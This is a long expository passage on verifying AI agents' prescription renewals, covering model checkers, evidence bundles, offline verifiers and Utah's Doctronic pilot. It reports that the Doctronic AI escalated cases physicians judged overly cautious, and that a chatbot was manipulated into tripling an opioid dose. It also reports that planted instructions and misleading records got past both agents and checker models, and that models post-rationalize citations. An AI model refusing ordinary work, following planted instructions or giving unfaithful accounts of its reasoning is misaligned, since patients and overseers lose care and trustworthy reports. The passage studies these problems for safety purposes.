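If the agent's summary for the metformin renewal leaves out a hospital doctor's advice to stop the drug, a checker that goes through the summary sentence by sentence may still find every sentence supported. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Eight designs of model checker gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was something added or altered. They did so 50% to 63% of the time when the error was an omission, and guessing would give 50%.

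Checkers did better when they first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. For a renewal, a clinic can write much of the list in advance: current kidney function, allergies, other drugs and any instruction to stop the drug.

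The patient's record can also be wrong. VeriFact treats the record as true, so a mistake can still count as support even if somebody later corrected it. AI-written notes may add to the problem. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) inserted tentative diagnoses into synthetic AI notes and found that they passed into later summaries and that standard measures did not detect them. The test was imperfect, because a clinician judged only 14 of 24 sampled insertions to be unsupported. But if one model writes "possible kidney disease" and a second copies it, a checker that compares the second note with the first will find support.

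### Using one model to check another

A clinic can consistently reject the agent's note and accept a verdict from another language model. The note is the agent's account of its own conduct, and experiments on faithfulness give reason to doubt such accounts. A separate checker compares the renewal with documents that other people can read. Researchers can measure its error rate against clinicians beforehand, and the clinic can require it to point to the passage behind each verdict. If it objects that the eGFR is 41, the pharmacist can check the creatinine report.

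This reply is weakest when the agent and the checker make the same mistake. The share of actions that are wrong and still get through is:

P(agent errs) × P(checker misses the error | agent errs)

A test on randomly planted errors may make the second factor look better than it is, because the errors an agent makes in practice tend to look convincing. Before the main Charité study, the checker stopped 24 of 25 scripted attacks in which the agent followed planted instructions. In the main study, where the misleading statements looked like ordinary clinical information, adding the checker to the rules reduced high-severity errors by only about a fifth.

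Using a stronger model as the checker didn't solve this. When Eminovic and colleagues repeated the runs of two agents with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker, it blocked about half as many actions as Gemma had, but the error rate was 2.1 percentage points higher, with an interval from 4.3 lower to 8.4 higher. One of the two agents was Gemma, so its original checker had been the same model, and replacing that checker made no clear difference there either. The test was small, but it suggests that the misleading document was the common source of error more than the model was.

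For the metformin renewal, a statement from the laboratory of its newest result is more useful than a second opinion on the same chart. A pharmacy could run its own checker instead of relying on the verdict in the operator's log, but only if it received the source documents.

### Removing evidence to see whether the action changes

Support is a relation between documents and an action, so a recipient who has both can examine it. To test influence, somebody has to run the agent again. For a piece of evidence *e*, such as the newest creatinine report:

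influence of *e* = P(renew | full record) − P(renew | record without *e*)

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a careful way to do this with agents that search for documents. The researchers delete one document from the results at one step, keep everything before that step unchanged, and let the agent continue from there.

If the action changes when evidence is removed, that evidence probably mattered. An unchanged action is harder to interpret, as in the deletion tests on exam questions, because other evidence may have been enough. *DataTrace* (2026) hid key evidence from an agent that was tracing faults in data systems. In 17 runs where the agent had found the right cause and seen most of the relevant evidence, its answer changed only twice. The researchers didn't check whether other evidence explained this. They also didn't repeat the runs with nothing hidden, so they can't tell how often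 the answer would have changed anyway.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show why that comparison matters. They copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model still correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, but now cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage. The model was small, and Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, had found rates of up to 57% with a different model. Another version of the test altered passages that had already been cited every time. These were still cited 79% to 90% of the time after the change, so the higher figures don't indicate a worse problem.

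Removing one item at a time can miss evidence that matters only in combination. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, hid findings from five small medical and general models, singly and in groups. Reviewers judged 11 of the combinations they examined to be clinically invalid; in one, "no recent travel" made a nerve disorder more likely. Testing single findings would have caught none of these, and testing pairs would have caught four.

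Deleting a finding also differs from reversing it. Without the line "no chest pain", the record doesn't show whether the patient has chest pain. If the newest creatinine report is deleted, the agent might fall back on last year's result and renew the metformin automatically, or it might stop because the result is missing. Changing the creatinine from 1.4 to 2.4 is a sharper test, because it gives an eGFR of about 21, well below the level at which US labelling rules out the drug. If the agent still proposes to continue metformin, the report has too little influence on its decision.

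Bao and colleagues used both methods on Decision2Care, the system that chooses from closed lists. When they withheld electrolyte, kidney and glucose results, the average probability of ordering electrolyte replacement fell by 0.33 and that of glucose control by 0.23. Most other changes were close to zero, as one would hope if a treatment depends on a few relevant results. When they replaced decisive results with normal ones, diagnostic accuracy fell from 86.5% to 22.2%, and the share of cases the system was confident about fell from about half to 4.2%.

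*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that removing a step puts an agent in a situation it would never normally meet, so its reaction may reveal little about ordinary use. It recommends having the agent repeat the step under the same conditions and measuring how often a different choice there changes the decision. The researchers know of no monitoring tool that records what this calculation needs. To investigate a bad metformin renewal by rerunning it, a clinic would need to have saved at least the model version, the instructions and every document the agent received, and it would have to do this for every renewal.

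## How a recipient checks the evidence, step by step

A pharmacist can't rerun the agent that renewed the metformin, but pharmacy software can check the records that come with the renewal. The clinic sends or preserves these records as an evidence bundle, a set of artifacts for one action that can be checked later or without a network connection. The recipient checks the bundle against a verification policy, a set of rules fixed in advance that specify which artifacts are required and how to assess them.

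Whether a bundle of evidence is enough depends on the policy. For example, a signed prescription with nothing attached satisfies a policy that requires only the prescriber's signature.

### An offline verifier for referrals, orders, results and claims

In *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) built a verifier for a four-step workflow. A general practitioner's agent refers a patient to a consultant, the consultant's agent orders an MRI scan, the imaging provider's agent returns the result, and a claim goes to an insurer. Each step is a signed message with its own bundle.

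They set out what each type of artifact can and cannot support. Applied to the MRI order, the list looks like this:

| Artifact | What it supports | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's signature | The consultant's agent wrote this order | That anyone logged or received it |
| Inclusion proof and signed checkpoint | The log contains the order | That the imaging provider received it |
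| Receipt signed by the provider | The provider admitted the order for processing | That anyone read it or did the scan |
| Witness's signature | A second key endorsed the checkpoint | That the log's operator showed everyone the same log |
| Extension proof | A later checkpoint extends an earlier one without changing it | That the log and the witness didn't collude |
| Delegation record | The agent had authority to act for the consultant | That the workflow was completed |

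The verifier needs only the bundle, some supporting files, and a local copy of the keys and the policy. It first checks that the required fields are present, that the message matches its digest, and that the sender's signature and the log proofs are valid. It then runs any further checks the policy requires. If a check fails, it rejects the bundle and reports which one.

accept = every check that the policy requires passes

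claim supported = the policy requires every check that the claim needs, and they all pass

The second rule keeps people from inferring too much from an acceptance. If the policy doesn't require a receipt, an accepted MRI order doesn't show that the imaging provider received it. Even under the strictest policy, acceptance doesn't show that the scan was appropriate, that anyone performed it, or that the agent was free of planted instructions.

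Alshammari and Bahsi generated 300 synthetic cases, which gave 1,200 valid bundles for timing the verifier. They also prepared 17 cases with one deliberate fault each, such as an altered message, a missing MRI result or a delegation record moved from another message. The verifier rejected all 17 under the strictest policy. These diagnostic tests covered known faults and did not include attempts by a determined attacker.

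Checking a claim took a median of 930 milliseconds, and each of the other steps took about 650. Claims take longer mainly because the verifier also has to check the MRI result behind them. Skipping the check of the witnessed log, which holds past checkpoints, cut the time for a claim to 352 milliseconds. That check reads all 1,200 records in the log twice and verifies two signatures on each record; those two readings took 583 milliseconds in a separate profiling run. At that rate, a log of a million records would take about eight minutes, so a national prescription network would need a method that doesn't read the whole log each time. Storage is less of a problem, since a claim and its supporting result together take up about 12 kilobytes, not counting the shared log.

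An earlier version had a flaw that matters for the metformin case. The researchers took a claim that cited one MRI result and substituted an older, genuine result for the same case and examination. The verifier accepted it all 50 times because every signature was valid. They changed the format so that the signed claim identifies the exact result it relies on, and the corrected verifier rejected the substitute all 50 times. But if the claim cites an outdated result, the reference matches and the claim still passes. Alshammari and Bahsi say their tests "do not establish global latestness".

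### Checking a whole case with A2A-CaseVerify

Alshammari and Bahsi's other system, A2A-CaseVerify, examines a whole case at once. Its healthcare rules require four events in order: a human doctor starts the case, an agent orders a test, the laboratory's agent returns a result, and the insurer's agent receives a claim. Each event must link to the one before it. The system returns a verdict of "supported" or "rejected" and lists every reason for a rejection.

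The software accepted a valid bundle and rejected 13 altered versions of it, giving the expected reason each time. In one version, the laboratory result was already missing when the digests were computed, so every digest matched. The software caught this only because of the rule that a claim needs a result.

A2A-CaseVerify doesn't independently check who sent a message or whether the sender had permission, and it needs a trusted digest of the case from when the case was preserved. Its checks took about a millisecond, but that figure comes from a separate verification routine and excludes program startup time, so it isn't comparable with the 930-millisecond figure.

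Neither system has a separate verdict for missing evidence, so Zhao's three verdicts are a better fit. A pharmacist needs that separate verdict because she should ask for a missing record, but should not fill the prescription if a record is contradictory.

### Eight checks on the metformin renewal

Suppose the pharmacy's policy gives each check one of three outcomes: pass, fail or missing. The software combines them as follows:

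- **Accept** if every required check passes.
- **Reject** if any required check fails.
- **Undecidable** if no check fails but a required artifact is missing.

In the first version of the case, the agent used the newest creatinine result, obtained a clinician's signature and sent the renewal at 09:31 on 9 November 2026. The pharmacy's software then does the following:

1. **Signatures and keys.** It verifies the signature on every artifact and looks up each public key on a trusted list. The list also records what each key may sign, so a laboratory's key cannot validate a grant.
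2. **Patient match.** It compares the identifiers on the renewal, the creatinine report and the other artifacts with the pharmacy's own record of the woman.
3. **Newest-result statement.** It computes the digest of the creatinine report and compares it with the digest in the laboratory's statement. The laboratory searched its records at 09:14, within the policy's limit of 24 hours.
4. **Grant.** It compares the agent, patient, drug, dose and quantity in the clinic's grant with those in the renewal.
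5. **Interaction attestation.** It checks that the drug interaction service reported no problem, and that the service's signed answer includes the list of drugs it considered. It then compares that list with the pharmacy's dispensing history. The check fails if the list leaves out a drug she is taking.
6. **Recalculated eGFR.** It applies the formula to the signed creatinine value and gets 41.
7. **Clinician's signature.** Because 41 is below 45, it looks for a clinician's attestation that covers this renewal and cites this creatinine report.
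8. **Independent record.** It checks a signed entry from the e-prescribing network, which confirms when the renewal left and that no earlier prescription used the same grant.

The order of the checks is partly practical, since there is little point in calculating an eGFR from a forged report. But if one check fails, the software should continue with the rest where it can, so that the clinic learns of every problem at once.

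The verifier also has to handle damaged files, and a pharmacy must never treat a crash as a successful check. An earlier version of Alshammari and Bahsi's verifier failed with an unhandled error on 280 of 400 damaged inputs, but the repaired version rejected all 400.

The software can run these checks offline if the bundle contains all the signed statements, but offline it cannot detect a creatinine result that arrived after 09:14.

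### Three versions of the renewal

| Check | Newest result, clinician signed | Superseded result | Grant log lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and keys | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Patient match | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Newest-result statement | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Grant | Pass | Pass | **Missing** |
| Interaction attestation | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Recalculated eGFR | 41 | 61 | 41 |
| Clinician's signature | Pass | Not required | Pass |
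| Independent record | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Verdict** | Accept | Reject | Undecidable |

The first version passes, so the pharmacist can treat it like any other valid prescription, still using professional judgement. For example, 2,000 mg a day is high for an eGFR of 41, so the pharmacist might call the clinician about it. The pharmacy should keep the bundle and the version of the policy it applied in case of a dispute.

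In the second version, the agent used the fourteen-month-old report, which has a genuine laboratory signature and is for the right patient. The eGFR comes to 61, so the clinic's standing grant covers the renewal and no clinician has to sign. But the clinic's ordinary software attached the laboratory's current statement, which lists the report with the value 1.4 as the newest. If the policy hadn't required this statement, the recipient would have accepted the renewal.

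The pharmacist should not fill this renewal, but should tell the clinic that the laboratory has a newer result so that a clinician can decide whether to continue the drug, lower the dose or stop it. The clinic should also look for other patients whose renewals relied on old results.

If the bundle had contained no statement from the previous 24 hours, the verdict would have been undecidable, and the pharmacy could have asked the laboratory for a current statement.

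The third version is like the first, except that the bundle gives only the grant's number. The pharmacy's software has to look up the grant at the clinic, which has lost its grant log for that morning. Zhao imagines a similar case in which a firm loses an hour of its authorisation log during a storage migration and an auditor cannot find the grant for an email. Zhao argues that it would be wrong to call this a violation, because the grant may have existed even though no record survives. If the log were complete and contained no such grant, rejection would be the right verdict.

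Logs can also lose entries through ordinary design choices. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) notes that Open Policy Agent, a program that decides whether to allow requests, holds its decision logs in memory before uploading them and drops the oldest entries when the buffer is full. Another system returns its decision before writing the record.

For the third renewal, the pharmacist should ask the clinic for another copy of the grant or a new one. A new grant would let the pharmacist fill the prescription today, but it would not show that the agent had permission at 09:31. If the woman has run out of tablets, a few days' supply may be reasonable where the law allows it, since a clinician has attested that she should continue. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a fault, separately from the verdict. The clinic could have avoided the problem by including the signed grant in the bundle.

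How a pharmacy handles an undecidable verdict should depend on the drug. Dispensing a few days' supply of metformin carries little risk, but a few days' supply of an opioid might be what a forger wants. The pharmacy should settle this in its policy so that busy staff don't have to decide while the patient waits.

### Keys and revocation

The first check depends on someone maintaining a trustworthy list of keys. Such lists already exist for some health records. The World Health Organization runs a directory where member states can submit public keys, so that other countries can verify signed records such as immunisation cards. According to WHO's *Global Digital Health Certification Network*, WHO takes no part in verification and holds no individual data. In the United States, CommonTrust Network's *Trusted issuers* describes a registry of hospitals, pharmacies, laboratories and other organisations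 that issue SMART Health Cards, a signed format for health records. A free app checks that nobody has altered a card and that its issuer belongs to the network.

A registry of this kind could help a pharmacist confirm a laboratory's key, but it would not be enough for the metformin bundle, which also needs keys for the clinic, the clinician, the interaction service and the prescription network. Alshammari and Bahsi want the approval of each key to cover what its holder may sign and organisations to keep old keys with the dates when they were valid, but their prototype does not automate any of this.

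Under WHO's technical guide for its network, a verifier must check the signature and other details, including the expiry dates of the key and the certificate, the revocation lists, the trust lists of both the issuing and the verifying authority, and whether the name matches an identity document. The certificate must also satisfy the verifying country's own rules.

US pharmacies already have a similar duty for some prescriptions. When a controlled-substance prescription arrives with the prescriber's own digital signature, eCFR's *Archiving the initial record* requires the pharmacy's software to verify the signature, check the revocation list and archive the signed record. The record must also show that the software verified the prescription on receipt. The rule shows that regulators consider such checks feasible in a pharmacy.

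Revocation always comes after the theft of a key, sometimes long after. Under the controlled-substance rules in the eCFR, prescribers have one business day after discovering that a signing device is lost or stolen to report it. Until the revocation takes effect, forged prescriptions pass the signature check. Afterwards, a thief can still backdate a forgery. Figuera therefore proposes relying on the time a public log received a signed receipt, not the time the signer wrote on it.

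### Independent signers and a suitable policy

One organisation may have made all six signatures in a bundle. In Alshammari and Bahsi's prototype, the log and its witness have different keys, but the same process signs for both. That is fine for testing software, and they say they assume the witness would be independent in any real deployment. In the metformin case, the clinic might run the agent, issue the grant, host a copy of the laboratory's results and sign the "newest result" statement from that copy. Each signature would be valid, but an error in the clinic's copy would go unnoticed.

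Asking who could make each signer produce a false statement is therefore more useful than counting signatures. The pharmacy's policy should name the organisations it accepts as signers of each artifact, including the laboratory for the newest-result statement.

A lax policy can also let bad evidence through. Alshammari and Bahsi tested ten bundles whose delegation record belonged to another message. Under a policy that skipped the delegation check, the verifier accepted all ten, as the researchers had expected. Their four optional requirements are off by default, so a careless installation would accept much more than its owner intended. A2A-CaseVerify's rules are instead part of its code and have no version number. If somebody changes them, the same bundle may get a different verdict, and the recipient couldn't trace the difference to a new version of the rules.

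If the clinic could choose the pharmacy's verification policy, it could leave out the newest-result statement and get the second renewal accepted. The recipient should therefore set the policy, or adopt one from a professional body or regulator, and publish it so that clinics know what to send. It should also require only records that clinics keep, because strict rules applied to incomplete records can block everything, as they did in *ClinGuard*'s bench tests.

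### Privacy

The metformin bundle contains a laboratory report, a list of the woman's other drugs and the names of the people who treated her, which is far more than an ordinary prescription reveals. A pharmacist has a good reason to see most of this, and US privacy law generally allows providers to share information for treatment. An insurer needs less, and a laboratory that receives an order usually doesn't need the patient's drug list.

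The clinic could send digests in place of some documents, but a digest alone does not hide a short value. Creatinine results up to 20 mg/dL have only about 200 possible values at one decimal place, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match. Combining the value with a long random number before hashing prevents this. The laboratory could protect each field of its report this way and sign the list of digests. The clinic would then disclose only the creatinine value, the date and the patient's identity, along with their random numbers. The pharmacist could use software to check these against the signed list without learning anything about the other tests.

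A trusted service could also check the full bundle and sign the verdict. Like a zero-knowledge proof, this could suit an insurer better than a pharmacist, but the insurer would have to trust the service. Alshammari and Bahsi describe bundles that disclose less as future work.

### Delay, cost and alert fatigue

At one second per prescription, checking 300 prescriptions a day would take five minutes of computer time. Gathering the evidence takes longer. In the metformin log, the clinician took more than 17 minutes to sign, and the agent also had to wait for responses from the laboratory and the interaction service. Most of this can happen before the prescription reaches the pharmacy, so the patient doesn't have to wait there. An outage at the laboratory would still delay the renewal, but a clinic can reduce the risk of the patient running out of tablets by starting a few days early.

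The larger burden is connecting the organisations. Laboratories would have to sign statements, clinics would have to issue grants in a standard format, and someone would have to run the key registry. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* acknowledges that collecting several attestations may be too burdensome for routine actions. Metformin renewals are among the most routine prescriptions. A pharmacy could reasonably ask for the full bundle only when the drug is risky or the eGFR is near the threshold, and accept a standing grant and a newest-result statement for the rest. It would still need the statement to tell which patients are near the threshold.

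Pharmacists already see many software warnings, and these checks would add more. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 renewals break the policy and 5% of the compliant ones lack an artifact. Even if the software flags all ten violations, it also flags about 50 compliant renewals, so about five out of six flags are false alarms. A pharmacist who sees that every day will start dismissing the flags without reading them.

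When a missing artifact makes a bundle "undecidable" rather than a "reject", software can send it back to the clinic automatically and involve the pharmacist only if the clinic doesn't respond in time. An accepted renewal needs no alert. For a rejection, a specific sentence, such as "the laboratory has a newer creatinine result, dated 3 November", is more useful than a general warning. Only a trial in working pharmacies could establish whether pharmacists would pay attention to it.

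### Small pharmacies

A large chain can buy new software once and use it in thousands of shops, while an independent pharmacy depends on its software supplier and has few staff to handle exceptions. Experience with the US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, which requires companies to trace prescription drugs through the supply chain, gives some idea of what to expect. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) reports that tracing individual packages has been persistently difficult, particularly for smaller pharmacies with fewer resources to build or adopt the systems.

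In August 2026, the FDA extended an exemption from some of the tracing requirements until 27 November 2027. It covers pharmacies whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians, according to the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. Qualifying pharmacies are exempt automatically and can keep using their current methods, as ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* explains. Small pharmacies have therefore had more than a decade to comply and still need more time, even though the system tracks boxes and doesn't have to interpret laboratory results.

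A similar exemption for checking agents' prescriptions would help small pharmacies but leave their patients less protected, because faulty or forged renewals would get through most easily at pharmacies that don't check. It would be better for the e-prescribing network or the pharmacy's software supplier to run the checks for every pharmacy and send the result with the prescription. The small pharmacy would have to trust that company, but if the bundle were included with the result, another party could repeat the check after a complaint.

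## What a pharmacist can check in the Utah prescription pilots

Doctronic's AI system has been renewing prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. According to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

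The waiver is a contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. Schedule A lists the rules that the state will not enforce, Schedule B contains Doctronic's proposal, which the company must follow, and Schedule C lists the drugs.

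### From the patient's request to the pharmacy

Schedule B sets out these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account, and an outside company verifies her identity to a federal standard.
2. She photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle. The AI reads the drug and dose from the picture and matches the name to her identity. If it can't, it turns her away.
3. Doctronic queries Surescripts, a company whose records show which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If a more recent prescription has a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
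4. The AI interviews the patient about the drug, the reason for taking it, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, recent illness, allergies and symptoms.
5. The AI applies "evidence-based clinical guidelines". It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.
6. The approved renewal goes to the pharmacy the patient has chosen.

The AI is not allowed to start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, so the federal rule on a pharmacist's "corresponding responsibility" doesn't apply. Schedule C has 192 entries, and metformin is number 126.

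Two of the checks are stronger than the rest because they rely on outside organisations. A forged photograph should not be enough to obtain a drug, because Surescripts can show whether a pharmacy ever filled the prescription. But Schedule B doesn't specify what happens when Surescripts has no record of the prescription. The AI must escalate cases with conflicting information, but it is unclear whether a missing record counts as a conflict.

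The interview is weaker evidence because all the information in it comes from the patient. The AI has to ask whether she has completed the appropriate laboratory tests, but Schedule B doesn't require it to obtain the results.

Physician review decreases over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Schedule B lists the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no scores that Doctronic must reach to enter the next phase.

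### What the company, the state and the pharmacist receive

Doctronic must log every decision point and make the log "available for review", to ensure "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". A log that Doctronic writes itself may not provide that, especially if the "reasoning" is the model's own account. The agreement doesn't specify who may review the log, how long Doctronic must keep it or whether anyone else holds a copy. It requires integrity checks in general terms and doesn't mention signatures.

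The state gets monthly reports and can ask for other relevant information, which might include log entries. The agreement doesn't explicitly give the state the right to inspect the log.

| | Doctronic | State | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | Identity check, photograph, Surescripts record and interview. *Not stated:* how long it keeps most of these | Redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. *Not stated:* access to the originals | The pharmacy's own dispensing history. *Not stated:* whether any source data come with the renewal |
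| Scope | The drug list and a limit on the number of renewals for each drug | The drug list, and the numbers of requests accepted and denied | Notice that the renewal came from an AI system, and the published drug list. *Not stated:* how many renewals the patient has already had |
| Steps | Log of every decision point, and physicians' reviews | Agreement rates, benchmark results, complaints and known harms | A way to reach a Doctronic physician. *Not stated:* access to the log, or whether a physician approved this renewal |

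Doctronic must clearly identify every AI-generated renewal to the pharmacist. The agreement does not specify whether the label must be a coded field or a line of text. Doctronic applies the label itself, so a renewal without one could still be AI-generated.

The prescriber's name may be misleading. Schedule A protects clinicians from licensing enforcement if they take part "solely by being the named prescriber". A pharmacist can confirm that the named physician is licensed, but not that the physician read the renewal. In Phase One a physician has already read it, in Phase Two one will read it later, and in Phase Three probably none will. The agreement doesn't require the renewal to show which phase applies, or the named prescriber to be the reviewer.

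This protection covers only clinicians who don't interact directly with a patient or another health care provider, so the named prescriber may have a reason to let a colleague take a pharmacist's call.

The patient may not be able to supply the missing information either. Schedule A exempts the AI system from a telehealth rule about keeping medical records and making them available to patients, although privacy law may still entitle her to what Doctronic holds.

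### The metformin renewal under these rules

Suppose the 68-year-old woman from the metformin example asks Doctronic for her renewal. The photograph she provides shows 1,000 mg twice daily, and Surescripts has the same prescription. When the AI asks about laboratory tests, she truthfully answers that she had a blood test last week, but she doesn't know that her creatinine has risen to 1.4. The AI approves a 90-day renewal, which in Phase Two or Three goes straight to the pharmacy.

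The pharmacist can check that metformin is on the published list and that the supply doesn't exceed 90 days. If the woman has filled the prescription there before, the pharmacist can also compare the strength and directions with the pharmacy's records. But Doctronic doesn't have to send anything that would show whether anyone looked at her kidney function.

The rule for approving the renewal is also missing. The invented clinic had an eGFR threshold of 45, which anybody with a creatinine result could apply. Utah's Schedule C gives each drug's name, class and usual conditions, but no doses or kidney function limits, and Schedule B doesn't name the guidelines the AI must apply. A pharmacist who calculated an eGFR of 41 from the creatinine result could worry about the dose, but couldn't tell whether the AI had broken a rule. Under the eight-check policy for the metformin bundle, the verdict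 would be undecidable.

The pharmacist can ask a Doctronic physician to review the renewal, or call the woman's own clinic. For some drugs, the pharmacist can also collect new evidence. According to a comment in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while Doctronic's system cannot.

### Results from the first five months

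In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from Phase One. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the same main figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

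A second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate. Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 65 or 66 |
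| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 4 or 5 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated, physician agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated, physician thought it too cautious | 9 |

The 91% agreement rate is more informative than the 97%. As Fierce Healthcare describes it, the second review covered only renewals that the first physician had not approved, so it could raise the rate but not lower it. A second physician might have questioned some of the approved renewals too.

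The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare also cautions that the sample was small and reports that the state has begun an independent review.

Even a perfect agreement rate would not show where a particular prescription came from. The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate "based on the information the AI had gathered". If the AI recorded that the woman's blood test was done but never saw the result of 1.4, a physician could reasonably agree with the renewal, and the case would count as a success. The rate also describes a group, so a pharmacist holding one renewal can't tell from it whether that renewal belongs with the 91% or the 9%.

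The 9% will matter more in later phases. In Phase One, a physician who wants a laboratory result can hold the renewal back, but in Phase Two the pharmacy receives the renewal before a physician reviews it. If the rate stayed the same, about one renewal in eleven would reach a pharmacy before a physician asked for more information.

The rate may change, though, because Doctronic can adjust the system. Its co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications after seeing the overly cautious decisions. But the state welcomes overcaution in a new system and says in its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. After an adjustment, the published rates would describe an older version, and the pharmacist can't tell which version produced a renewal.

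Fierce Healthcare also reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in Phase Two, but the agreement requires them to review every decision in that phase. The agreement allows changes to the proposal only with written approval.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, has an earlier update covering about the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases where its system and its physicians disagreed as posing from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk".

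The update also mentions a third-party security test that found possible weaknesses. By then, Mindgard had got Doctronic's public chatbot to triple an opioid dose. The Office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". A pharmacist also has to consider atypical users, such as someone who edits a photograph of a pill bottle.

### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

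The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and in a letter of 20 April it recommended suspending the programme immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it went out, and that the AI's assessment covered the same things as a clinician's. They added that practising clinicians had vetted the plan beforehand, that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before Phase Two, and that pharmacists and patients could always ask for a physician. They also complained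 that the board had acted outside a public meeting. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

The reply is convincing for Phase One, when Doctronic's physicians were already deciding on each renewal, which was the board's central demand. It is much weaker for the later phases. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that designs like this make human review "episodic rather than continuous". In a joint letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was "clear, independently validated evidence" that they were safe and effective. Agreement rates from the company's own physicians would not meet that standard.

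Doctronic's founders answered that patients are already at risk because they can't get renewals in time. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* quotes their estimate that 125,000 people die each year from not taking their medication as prescribed. Many of those deaths are unrelated to renewals. Matt Pavelle, one of the founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. The state acknowledges in its three-month update that there is no robust evidence yet of the pilot's benefits. Still, a pharmacist who turns away every renewal with incomplete evidence would leave some patients without drugs they need.

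By the summer, the Office and the board had set up a joint working group.

### Dispensing history or a full health record

The critics also objected that Doctronic didn't have patients' full health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, discusses this issue. A dispensing history shows which drugs pharmacies supplied. A health record may also contain blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergies, hospital notes and laboratory results such as creatinine, which the memorandum names as relevant to metformin. It may also show that a doctor has stopped a drug that still looks active in the dispensing data.

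The Office mainly defends the pilot by arguing that ordinary renewals often rest on no better data. Emergency departments prescribe without a patient's full record. In primary care, covering clinicians work through queues of refill requests with limited review of each. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose records they have never seen. Most states let pharmacists refill a long-term drug from the dispensing history if they can't reach the prescriber, and Utah's rule allows 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Requiring a full record from Doctronic would therefore hold it to a standard that several conventional services don't meet.

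The Office acknowledges the argument's limits. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Missing history also matters most for the long-term conditions that Doctronic handles. There is little precise national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal.

The comparison is even weaker for a recipient. A pharmacist who gives an emergency refill has the prescription on file and decides on evidence she can see. When Doctronic sends a renewal, she has to rely on someone else's checks. A fault in one AI system can also affect every patient who uses it, while hurried clinicians make different mistakes. Parity is a reasonable argument for allowing the pilot with limited data, but it gives the pharmacist no evidence about the renewal in front of her.

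The Office considered three options:

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do | The Office's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Renew only if it can retrieve the patient's record, or if she agrees to a free telehealth appointment | Closest to what critics want, but would restrict access, including for the roughly 22% of Utah adults without a primary care provider |
| B | Recommend the same two choices, let her decline both and record her reason | Recommended |
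| C | Nothing new | No added obstacle for patients, but leaves the information gap |

Even Option A would not guarantee a creatinine result, because the patient could choose the appointment instead of the record. Under Option B, she could decline both and still get her metformin.

The Office preferred B to A partly because the drug list already excluded the drugs for which a full record would matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Metformin is hard to reconcile with that reasoning, because it is on the list and the memorandum itself gives kidney function as a reason to want the full record.

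The memorandum also proposes laboratory requirements for other drugs on the list:

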